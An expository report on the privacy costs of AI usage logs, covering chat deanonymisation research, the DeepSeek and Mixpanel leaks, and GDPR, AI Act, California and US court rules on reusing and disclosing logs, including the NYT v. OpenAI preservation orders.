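Companies often try to protect people by showing only totals and averages. *Observable...Yet Still Private?* (Easdon and Berchtold, 2025) presents research on reconstructing individual records from aggregated data about user sessions. Both researchers work at Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, so they found this weakness in the kind of product their employer makes.

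The simplest attack of this type is subtraction. Suppose the bank's dashboard hides figures for groups of fewer than ten people. A manager asks how many times the legal team of 11 set off the self-harm classifier, and the answer is seven. The manager then asks about the ten team members who use Windows, and the answer is zero. The one person with a Mac must have set off all seven alerts, although both answers followed the rule. Adding a little random noise to every answer can prevent this, but it makes small counts less useful for finding misuse.

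### Chat logs without names

Removing names from prompts protects people less than it seems to, because the subject matter and writing style remain. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, 2026) studied services that forward prompts to a model without the sender's account or network address. They turned conversations into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and matched each anonymous conversation with the closest one from a known user.

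They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of coding-agent users, but for only about 10% of ordinary chat users. At that setting, they wrongly matched 10% of people who had no earlier history with the provider. If known and unknown people used such a service in equal numbers, wrong matches among chat users would be about as common as right ones. The result for coding-agent users is more worrying, though it rests on only about 30 known users. Using software to rewrite the prompts and hide personal details and style made almost no difference. Matching worked less well when the known conversations were older, which is an argument for deleting identified histories promptly.

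That attack requires the provider's own records, but an outsider can use the web instead. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used AI agents to link six of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to their published work. The interviews came from a set of 1,250 that Anthropic had released. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues built an automated method that identified nine of 33 scientists in the same set. Chat logs can contain similar clues. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an agent examined 1,916 ChatGPT sessions that contained no names, email addresses or file paths, and correctly named one member of a research group of at most 12 people.

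*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how well masking hides people's identities, using 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had discussed their work publicly on Reddit. The best models identified almost half of these people. When Wen and Li masked names, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had been able to identify, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. In Anthropic's set of real interviews, Wen and Li verified matches for only 43, or 3.4%. That figure is a better guide to the risk for an ordinary employee, because the Reddit users had chosen to be easy to find online. A scientist with a published project or a lawyer with a well-known case is much more likely to be identified than the average suggests.

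Someone can also learn a lot about a user without knowing their name. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After removing messages in which users described themselves, they used a model to infer each person's country, gender and age. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Most of the information about country and gender was in the first 5% of a history, so a short retention window would do little to hide them.

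The model's mistakes can also do harm. It misidentified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as being from other countries, often the United States or Britain, because it associated technical skill with men and the West. An investigator who used such a profile to judge whether an account's activity was suspicious would make more errors about some groups than others.

### What a firm stands to lose

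An exposed log can harm a firm even if nobody can identify any employee from it. Source code in the log may contain passwords or flaws that an attacker could exploit. Prompts may include a client's unpublished accounts or a draft bid. If a drug company asks about one molecule repeatedly for a month, a rival who sees the questions could infer where its research is heading. Trade-secret law generally protects only information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so a firm may have to explain why it let another company store that information.

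Law firms also worry about legal privilege, which lets clients keep confidential exchanges with their lawyers from the opposing side. Disclosure to outsiders can weaken or end that privilege, so a partner who pastes a client's account of events into a model will want to know who can read the log. This helps explain why regulated firms resisted Anthropic's 30-day rule, even though the rule concerned safety.

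Agents make the exposure much larger. A person using a chatbot chooses what to paste, but an agent opens files without being told which ones, and their text goes to the model in the next request. Suppose a programmer at the bank types "fix the failing test" and the agent reads 30 files of 2,000 tokens each. The provider then receives 60,000 tokens of the bank's files. If the agent sends the same files at each of 20 steps, a log of full requests would contain 1.2 million tokens, most of them duplicates.

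One of those files might be a table of the bank's customers. These customers have never used the model and have no account with its developer, so they could not have changed a privacy setting or agreed to monitoring. The programmer may not know that the agent opened the table.

### Two leaks in 2025

Logs can reach new readers when staff read chats, when firms sell them, or when courts order companies to keep them. Logs can also be exposed by mistake or stolen. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek without a password. It held more than a million lines of operational logs, which included users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of internal systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, about three weeks before Wiz published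 its findings, but their age doesn't establish how long the database was open.

Engineers use logs like these to keep a service running. A user who had read only about DeepSeek's chat history settings would have had no reason to expect the logs to contain a second copy of their chats.

The other leak exposed metadata rather than chats. Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how people used the website where OpenAI's business customers manage their accounts. In November 2025 an attacker copied some of this data, including names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November but didn't give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November, so OpenAI couldn't see whom to warn for 16 days. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. The data identified people likely to hold valuable access keys and included their email addresses,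 so a thief could send them convincing fake messages to steal a key like the bank's.

### Does monitoring change what people ask?

Logs may also do harm even when nobody misuses them, through a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activity because they think someone is watching. EFF predicts, for example, that people will stop asking a chatbot how to leave an abusive partner.

Much of the evidence compares behaviour before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the revelations. He found a sudden drop of about 20% to 30%, depending on the method, followed by a downward trend. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google search data from many countries and found a fall of a few per cent in searches that people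 considered likely to get them into trouble with the US government.

Both studies compare the same subjects over time, so another event in the same months could explain part of the change. Interest in terrorism, for example, rises and falls with the news. Page views also do not show who stopped reading or why. Experiments avoid confusing the effect of surveillance with that of other events by assigning people at random. Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of 255 participants about government surveillance before showing them a Facebook post about US air strikes. The reminder made some people less willing to voice an opinion that they thought was unpopular. But she measured only what people said they would do, and she asked them immediately after the reminder.

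There is less evidence about chatbot users. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, and the typical user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. People clearly confide in chatbots even though their messages are logged. But a chat history contains only the questions someone chose to ask, so it does not reveal how many they held back. A provider could learn more by announcing a longer retention window to randomly chosen customers first and comparing how often each group asked about health or law. To do so, it would have to classify their prompts.

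### Which fields detection needs

The next table compares the privacy cost of each field with its use in detecting misuse.

| Field | What it can reveal about an innocent user | What detection needs it for | A less revealing form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, responses and files | Health, clients, source code and often identity | Blocking requests as they arrive; reconstructing incidents | Storage only for flagged accounts |
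| Tools and websites an agent used | Deals, legal disputes and research plans | Reconstructing what an agent did | Broad categories, with details stored separately |
| Classifier results | That someone wrote about suicide or weapons | Finding patterns in one account | Only the categories linked to serious misuse |
| Network addresses and payment cards | Identity and location | Linking accounts and spotting stolen keys | Keyed hashes, which still show exact matches |
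| Times and token counts | Working hours and workload | Spotting stolen keys | Hourly totals |
| Names and email addresses in analytics | Whom to target with fake messages | Nothing that account records do not already provide | None stored |
| Size and timing of each packet | The probable topic | None of the four detection tasks | None stored |

A company could drop the last two rows with almost no loss to safety. Hourly totals would also have been enough to expose the thief who sent 2,000 requests an hour with the bank's key. Keyed hashes have a larger drawback, because an investigator could no longer see that two different addresses belonged to the same hosting company.

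The conflict is hardest to avoid for stored content, in the first row, because it reveals the most about innocent people and is also what an investigator needs to identify victims. In the earlier hypothetical example, a provider that began storing content only when it flagged an account would keep the text of 190 accounts instead of a million. But it would not have the prompts sent before the flag, which may identify the first victims.

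## When data-protection law allows a second use

In the European Union, a company that wants to reuse a log containing personal data for safety oversight must work out who is responsible for the new use, what legal basis that use has, whether its purpose is compatible with the original one, how little data would be enough and when to delete it. Deciding that safety matters more than privacy does not exempt the company from these steps. It must also be able to prove that it took them, so a developer with good reasons for monitoring but no record of those reasons can still break the law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of the law, describes this duty to demonstrate compliance as the GDPR's conceptual innovation.

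### What counts as personal data

The GDPR applies only to data about identifiable living people, so it normally doesn't cover the number of chips a developer rented, but it does cover the name of the engineer who ordered them.

Recital 26, an explanatory note in the General Data Protection Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), gives the test for whether a person is identifiable. A company must consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Network addresses often meet this test. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about German government websites, the EU's Court of Justice held that even an address that changes with each connection is personal data if the website's operator has legal means of identifying the visitor through the internet provider.

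A company that replaces names with codes, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation, still holds personal data if it can reverse the codes. But the Court of Justice held in 2025 that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. Suppose two AI developers exchange payment-card numbers, hashed with the same secret key, to find banned users. If both have the same customer on file, each can recognise the customer, so the hash is personal data for both.

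Prompts usually count as personal data even without an account name. Pham and colleagues linked anonymous conversations to known users, so a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could identify the writers.

### Who is responsible for the new use

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When the bank sends prompts to the model's developer, the bank is normally the controller and the developer its processor. Under Article 28, a processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If a processor starts deciding for itself why and how to use the data, it becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis and is directly responsible to the people whose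 data it uses.

Whether safety monitoring has this effect depends on what the developer is looking for. Processors have their own legal duty to keep data secure, so checking whether a thief is using the bank's key is part of the job the bank hired the developer to do. Searching the same prompts for virus research serves a purpose the developer chose. The developer could argue that the bank instructed the search by agreeing to it in the contract. That argument is weak if the developer writes the rules, applies them to every customer and refuses to sell the service without them, because European regulators look at who actually makes the decision, whatever the contract calls the parties.

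The change of role also creates work for the bank. In 2022 guidance, France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, said that a processor may reuse a customer's data for its own purposes only if the customer has checked that the particular reuse is compatible with the original purpose and has authorised it in writing. General permission for any future use is not enough. The bank would have to consider both its programmers' prompts and the table of customers that an agent happened to open.

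Bills and sign-in records are simpler because the provider creates them to run its own business, so it is normally their controller from the start. A developer that offers a chatbot directly to consumers is also normally the controller of their prompts from the start.

### The compatibility test

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2018) lists three ways to justify using personal data for a new purpose. The person can consent, a proportionate EU or national law can provide for the use, or the company can show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Consent is of little use for detecting misuse, because someone misusing the system would refuse it. Consent from employees is also doubtful, because they may not feel free to say no.

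Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for judging compatibility, though a company may need to consider others. The next table applies the five to three possible reuses.

| Factor | Billing records, to find large training runs | Security logs, to find misuse | Stored prompts, to find dangerous research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Moderate, since both involve measuring the use of hardware | Close for stolen keys, looser for fraud or propaganda | Weak if the provider stored the prompts so that users could continue a chat |
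| Context and expectations | A contract between businesses | Users expect a service to look for intruders | Many users expect confidentiality |
| Nature of the data | Mostly about companies | Network addresses, times and classifier results | Health, politics, clients and unpublished research |
| Consequences | An inspection of the firm | Suspension, or a report to the police | Suspension, a report to the police, or exposure of someone's work |
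| Possible safeguards | Company totals without employees' names | Hashing, early deletion and human checks | Automatic screening, narrow categories and few reviewers |

There is no formula for weighing the factors. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a German IT lawyer's commentary, explains that the test becomes stricter as the consequences become more serious, and that good safeguards may decide a close case in favour of the second use. The Court of Justice also requires a "concrete, coherent and sufficiently close link" between the purposes.

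*Digi* (2022), a case from Hungary, shows that data copied for a compatible use can still be kept unlawfully. After a server fault, the telecoms company Digi copied customers' data into a test database. The Court accepted that testing and correcting errors could be compatible with the original purpose of serving those customers. But Digi did not delete the copy when the tests were over, and an ethical hacker got into it more than a year after Digi created it. The Court held that keeping the data longer than the tests required broke the separate rule on storage. A safety team that copies security logs for an investigation could break the same rule by keeping the copy longer than the investigation requires.

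Research and statistics count as compatible purposes, but calling monitoring "research" may not be enough to qualify. According to Helbing, the Court of Justice interprets the exemption narrowly, and it does not cover purely commercial product improvement. For statistics, Recital 162 rules out using the results to support decisions about a particular person. A developer could therefore count how many prompts concern viruses, but could not use those results to decide whose account to close.

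### A dispute about the legal basis

Lawyers disagree about whether a compatible purpose needs its own legal basis. Under Recital 50, a company needs no separate basis for a compatible purpose beyond the one that allowed the original collection. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, welcomes this because finding another basis can be burdensome. Helbing considers the recital's wording misleading and argues that every use needs a basis under Article 6(1). On this view, the original basis may still cover the new use, but the company must check again whether that use is necessary.

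Suppose the bank's developer keeps sign-in records because it needs them to perform its contract. Hogan Lovells' reading is that a search for misuse can also rest on the contract if it is compatible with the original purpose. Helbing's reading is that the developer must ask whether the contract really requires the search and, if not, find another legal basis. Helbing's reading requires one more written assessment, but it is safer to follow because recitals help to interpret a law's articles and cannot override them.

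The likely alternative is legitimate interest. The company must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data for that interest, and weigh the interest against the rights of the people concerned. The weighing again takes into account what those people would reasonably expect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepts that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for AI models. People can object to the use, and the company may override an objection only if it can show compelling reasons.

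Claiming a legitimate interest does not prove that this legal basis applies. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) describes an AI security tool that sends its makers a log of every session unless the operator opts out. The makers rely on their legitimate interest in improving security tools. Before delivering the data, they remove the fields that show whose session it was. They also describe the data as users' contribution in return for a free product. That explains why they want the logs, but it does not show that they need a log of every session.

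Whatever the basis, a company must tell people about the new purpose before reusing their data. A developer can do this without revealing its detection rules, for example by announcing that it will check sign-in records for evidence that someone is using its model to attack computer networks.

### Billing records and large training runs

A compute provider faces few obstacles under the GDPR if it uses its bills to estimate how much computation a customer used for training. The figures it needs describe a company, and it can leave out the names of the staff who placed the order. The same figures are personal data if the customer is a self-employed researcher, but very few individuals rent thousands of chips.

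Even where it involves personal data, this reuse would probably pass the test. The data are not sensitive, and the main consequence is an inspection of a company. The provider could rely on a legitimate interest, or on a legal obligation if lawmakers required the estimates. It could delete employees' details on the usual schedule and keep only the company's monthly totals, which would be enough to find a 90-day run.

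This conclusion is less certain if several providers pool their records to find a run split among different accounts. To link two customers, they might need to compare personal data on directors, owners and payment cards. The providers would need a stronger justification for sharing this data, preferably a law that names the recipient and limits what it may do. For a single provider, contracts and trade secrets are likely to cause more difficulty than data protection.

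Telephone companies have much less freedom with their billing records. Article 6 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires them to erase or anonymise traffic data, such as the number called and the time, when they no longer need it to carry the call. They may keep what they need for billing, but only while the customer can still challenge the bill or the company can still claim payment. Only staff with certain tasks, such as billing, customer enquiries and fraud detection, may handle this data. A telephone company therefore cannot keep old itemised bills for safety research just because the new purpose seems compatible with the original one.

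This rule probably does not apply to most AI records. It covers publicly available communications services, such as internet access and messaging between people. Someone who asks a model a question is not messaging another person, and a company that rents out chips is not carrying messages. But AI companies could copy the rule's main idea of deleting data when its original purpose ends. If the bank has a year to dispute its bill, the developer could delete each request's token count after that year and keep only the annual total for its accounts.

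### Security logs and misuse

A developer's best legal argument is for reusing security logs. Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, as long as the use of data is strictly necessary and proportionate. Its examples include preventing unauthorised access and stopping attacks that overload a service. Looking for an intruder who signs in with the developer's own credentials fits this description well. This is hardly a second use, because the developer kept the sign-in records to detect such intrusions.

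Recital 49 is less clear about a customer who uses a valid account to attack other firms, because the developer's own systems are then working normally. A strict reader could argue that the recital protects only a company's own services and those of its clients, and that AI developers are not among the organisations it lists. But the recital refers to "a network or an information system" without requiring the company to own it, and its list includes security firms and emergency response teams, which protect other people's networks.

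The second reading seems better, but a developer does not have to win this argument, because Recital 49 only gives an example of a legitimate interest. Article 6 also accepts the interests of third parties, and firms under attack have an interest in stopping the attack. Searching the logs for propaganda or for users of a banned resale service needs a separate justification, because neither propaganda nor use of such a service necessarily threatens anyone's network.

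Using security logs to find cyberattacks is therefore likely to be lawful if the developer announces the purpose, starts with metadata and deletes the records within weeks. A person should also check each case before the developer suspends an account, because Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Losing access to a chatbot may not be that serious, but losing a coding agent could be for a freelance programmer who depends on it.

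Under Recital 50, a company has a legitimate interest in telling the authorities about possible criminal acts or threats to public security and giving them the relevant data. This applies to individual cases, or to several cases connected with the same crime or threat. The developer could give the police the thief's network addresses and the times of the requests, but could not use Recital 50 to justify a daily feed of every flagged account. A binding duty of secrecy can also rule out a report.

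### Stored prompts and dangerous research

Whether a developer may search stored prompts for safety purposes depends heavily on why it stored them. If it told customers at the start that it stored prompts to detect dangerous uses, then searching them for virus research is part of the original purpose. The compatibility test does not apply, although the developer must still justify the storage. If it stored the prompts only so that users could return to old chats, a general search would probably fail the test, because the link between the two purposes is weak, the data are revealing and most users would not expect the search.

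A developer that starts to keep prompts it used to discard cannot rely on Article 6(4), because it has no earlier collection to put to a second use. It needs a legal basis for the new store from the first day.

Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as data revealing health, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not on the list. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. A month of prompts from a popular chatbot would contain many sensitive items. On a strict reading, the developer would need each user's explicit consent or a law that permits the monitoring for reasons of substantial public interest.

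Developers can answer that they are looking for virus research, not anyone's illnesses, and that such a strict rule would make it almost impossible to store any free text. They can also cite a 2019 ruling in which the Court applied the prohibition to search engines more flexibly, within the limits of the operator's responsibilities and powers. Neither case concerned safety monitoring, so the question remains open.

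The most defensible arrangement is to automatically screen each prompt for a short list of serious dangers as it arrives, and store only the flagged exchanges. A few specialists could then read those exchanges. Their review matters because most people who ask about dangerous viruses are doing legitimate work. Storing every user's prompts for 30 days to search them later is much harder to justify. Parliament and the member states could provide a firmer legal basis by passing a law, but it would have to be proportionate. The Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected the retention of everyone's telephone data to fight crime.

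### Keeping data before anyone knows it matters

Privacy advocates can object that data minimisation rules out this kind of storage altogether. The developer does not know which prompts or sign-ins will matter until it discovers an attack, so it cannot say that it needs any of them when it stores them.

The law's text and history give this objection some support. Under Recital 39, a company must limit storage to a "strict minimum". *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a scholarly account, notes that many big-data enthusiasts wanted to abolish purpose limitation, but the GDPR kept it. Helbing considers analysis "to obtain new insights" too vague to count as a specified purpose. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) describes organisations that store every kind of log for possible future use. It cites a 2022 case in which the Belgian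 regulator reprimanded a company for keeping too much information in its logs of deletion requests.

A company can have a precise purpose without knowing which record will serve it. A shop films every customer because it can't tell in advance who will steal. The European Data Protection Board accepts such cameras, but in its 2019 guidelines it suggests deleting the footage after a few days in most cases and requires a fuller justification for keeping it beyond 72 hours. The Court of Justice's ruling in *Breyer* also supports this argument. German law, strictly interpreted, stopped website operators from keeping visitors' IP addresses after a visit, even to defend against attacks. The Court held that a national rule could not exclude the operators' interest in defending their sites without allowing it to be weighed against the visitors' rights.

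This reply works only for a narrow purpose, such as "to find out which organisations an intruder reached through a stolen account", and not for one as broad as "AI safety". The company must also show why less revealing data would not be enough, and justify the chosen time window with evidence of how long attacks go unnoticed.

A developer can probably meet these conditions if it keeps sign-in times and network addresses for several weeks. The case for storing all prompts is considerably weaker, because they may include things people would tell only a doctor. If a developer cannot show that keeping logs for 30 days would reveal serious misuse that seven days would miss, data minimisation requires the shorter period.

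### The AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act also has logging rules, but they serve a different purpose. They apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used to select job applicants, to judge whether someone can repay a loan, and for certain police and border work. A general chatbot or coding agent is not high-risk merely because someone could misuse it. The rules would normally cover the bank's software for scoring loan applicants but not its coding agent.

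Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people recognise when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, follow its performance after sale, and monitor it in use. The Act sets a minimum list of fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

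Makers of other high-risk systems must decide what to record. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 12 into questions for a company that uses a language model in hiring. The questions cover how detailed the log is, whether the company would notice if someone altered or deleted an entry, and how logging affects performance. They also cover whether the log includes requests to any outside model, the model's answers and its version. With those details, an investigator could tell whether an unfair rejection came from the recruiter's software or the model behind it.

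Article 19 requires the system's maker to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless EU or national law, "in particular" the law on personal data, provides otherwise. This exception may allow the GDPR's general rule on storage to shorten the six months whenever a company no longer needs the data. Or the six months may be a legal obligation that itself justifies the storage, so that only a more specific rule can override it.

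A company can avoid much of this conflict by keeping a record of the event and removing unnecessary details about the person. A hiring log, for example, could store the time, the model's version, the score and a code for the applicant. The applicant's CV could be kept in a separate file with its own deletion date.

These duties do not support keeping everyone's prompts for six months to find misuse, because Article 12 mainly concerns risks from the system itself, such as a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly. The European Commission also advises that a company that collected data to meet a legal requirement may not use it beyond what that law covers without new consent or another legal basis. An employer could not, for example, turn its hiring logs into a general record of how quickly its recruiters work.

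No company has to follow these logging rules yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. According to a law firm's summary for the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York, the Act's basic structure remains intact.

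### Proposals to change the GDPR

The amendments to the GDPR, a separate part of the same package, are not yet law. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own. *Digital Omnibus*, a report dated 7 December 2026 by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, says that Parliament has paused its talks because its largest political group, the EPP, is split.

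The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not automatically count as personal because somebody could use it to identify a person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this, kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymisation. The Commission's version could have taken some coded security logs outside the GDPR for companies unable to reverse the codes. The Court's 2025 ruling may already allow this for some recipients, but each company has to check whether it has the means to identify people.

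Another proposal would make it easier to rely on legitimate interest. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft that predates the final October text, confirms that developing and using AI may be a legitimate interest. Under the draft, a company weighing that interest should consider whether it benefits society. A developer could use this wording to defend its search for dangerous research, but it would still have to show that it needed the data and had protected the people concerned.

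The draft is less permissive about sensitive data. It would allow traces of such data to remain in an AI system or its training material if the developer had tried to keep them out, but this exemption would not cover what users give the system while using it. Agence Europe, a news service, describes this limit as excluding data collected through prompts. Under that wording, a developer that stored chats for safety monitoring would face the same problem with Article 9 as it does today.

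The member states also want to relax the ePrivacy rule on reading information from a user's device. White reports that companies would not need consent when they must read the information to keep the device secure. The change could matter for a coding agent that sends telemetry from a programmer's computer, although protecting that computer is a narrower aim than looking for misuse of the model.

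Ministers say the package simplifies the rules without reducing protection. In The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, promises to maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights". The Austrian privacy group noyb calls the changes "massive loopholes for AI" in its statement *AI* (2026). The changes would probably affect safety monitoring less than either side suggests, because a company would still have to justify each purpose and how long it keeps the data.

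### California and the rest of the United States

California's rule resembles the European test but is easier to satisfy. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the original purpose, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which the information was collected. State regulations tie this to what consumers would reasonably expect, given their relationship with the business, the kind of information and how clearly the business explained its plans. If the new purpose does not meet the standard, the business needs consent.

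A Californian business, unlike a European one, does not need a legal basis before it starts processing personal data. The Act also lists "security and integrity" among a business's permitted purposes, and defines the phrase broadly to include resisting malicious or illegal actions and protecting people's physical safety. A search for someone trying to make a virus more dangerous fits this definition much better than it fits Recital 49, though the business must still keep the search proportionate.

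The rules for cloud companies are looser too. A service provider, roughly the Californian equivalent of a processor, may use a client's data to investigate security incidents or protect against illegal activity, even if the contract does not mention it. In the bank's case, the developer could examine the thief's requests without the dispute over roles that might arise in Europe. But the Act protects only California residents, and many small businesses are exempt.

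The United States has no general federal law on reusing personal data. Separate laws cover areas such as health care, banking and children's data, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer promised to use its logs only for billing and then searched them for misuse, the Commission could treat the broken promise as deception. A developer that had reserved the right to use its logs for safety would be in a much stronger position. Where no state or sector law applies, the company's privacy policy largely determines which second uses are lawful.

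## When courts, police and governments obtain the logs

A privacy policy binds the company that wrote it, but a court can still order the company to keep a log or hand it over. If a developer stores prompts to look for virus research, the police can ask for them later, and so can a newspaper suing the developer over something else.

### Chats that users had deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and other newspapers and authors brought similar cases. When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. The newspapers wanted those chats as possible evidence, and on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI (2025) objected that the order was unprecedented and threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people.

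OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, free and paid, and business customers who used the API without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Customers with zero data retention were also unaffected, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts. The order would still have covered questions that an employee of a bank with zero data retention asked from a personal account.

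The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), dated 9 October, ended the general duty from 26 September, after 136 days. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the output of accounts linked to about 90 websites that the newspapers had listed, wherever the users were. Later in October, OpenAI said that the remaining data dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could open it.

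A retention window therefore limits only what a company keeps by choice. Someone in Chicago who deleted a chat in late April 2025 had good reason to expect it to be gone by the end of May, but OpenAI could still have had it in October.

### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers also wanted to read ordinary chats. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which gives one party's view of the case, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) describes a later request for 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, and the newspapers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position, proposing to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works.

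Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that Wang refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

The judges wanted the unrelated chats because of OpenAI's defence that training on articles is "fair use", an exception to copyright that depends partly on whether the use harms the market for the originals. Experts need to see what ChatGPT normally produces to judge whether people use it as a substitute for newspapers. Ordinary chats were therefore useful as evidence, and their lack of connection to any wrongdoing did not protect the people who wrote them.

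Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the plaintiffs could use the material. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

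Removing names is probably the weakest of these safeguards, since researchers have identified people from chats without names or email addresses. The access controls matter more. OpenAI says it designed them to prevent the Times from copying or printing material that is not directly relevant.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles. In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and hiding its ability to search them. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", as Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported. By early November the court still had not decided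 whether the training was fair use, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### When US police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so it does not restrict a newspaper's demands for logs in a lawsuit. When the police want a log, a court decides whether obtaining it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. If it does, it counts as a search, and the police usually need a warrant.

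Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police had a telephone company record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because callers know they are giving the numbers to the company. Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to network addresses and to the sender and recipient of an email.

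The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The police had obtained months of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search, partly because the records were so revealing and partly because people need to carry a phone to take part in modern life, so the suspect had not really chosen to share every movement.

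*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, the police used a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a certain time. The suspect had switched on Google's location history, but the Court held by six votes to three that obtaining the data was still a search (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the case concerned only a few hours of data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

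Neither case concerned chatbots. Before the Court decided *Chatrie*, De Mello Barreto (2025) applied the *Carpenter* factors to chatbots in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*. Chats can reveal intimate thoughts directly, and a very large number of people use chatbots. The weakest point in the argument for protection was that users consciously type each question, whereas a phone reports its location automatically. *Chatrie* makes that weakness less serious because the suspect there had also made a choice. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court had already protected the content of emails held by a provider. The claim to protection is therefore strong for prompts but weak for token counts and bills.

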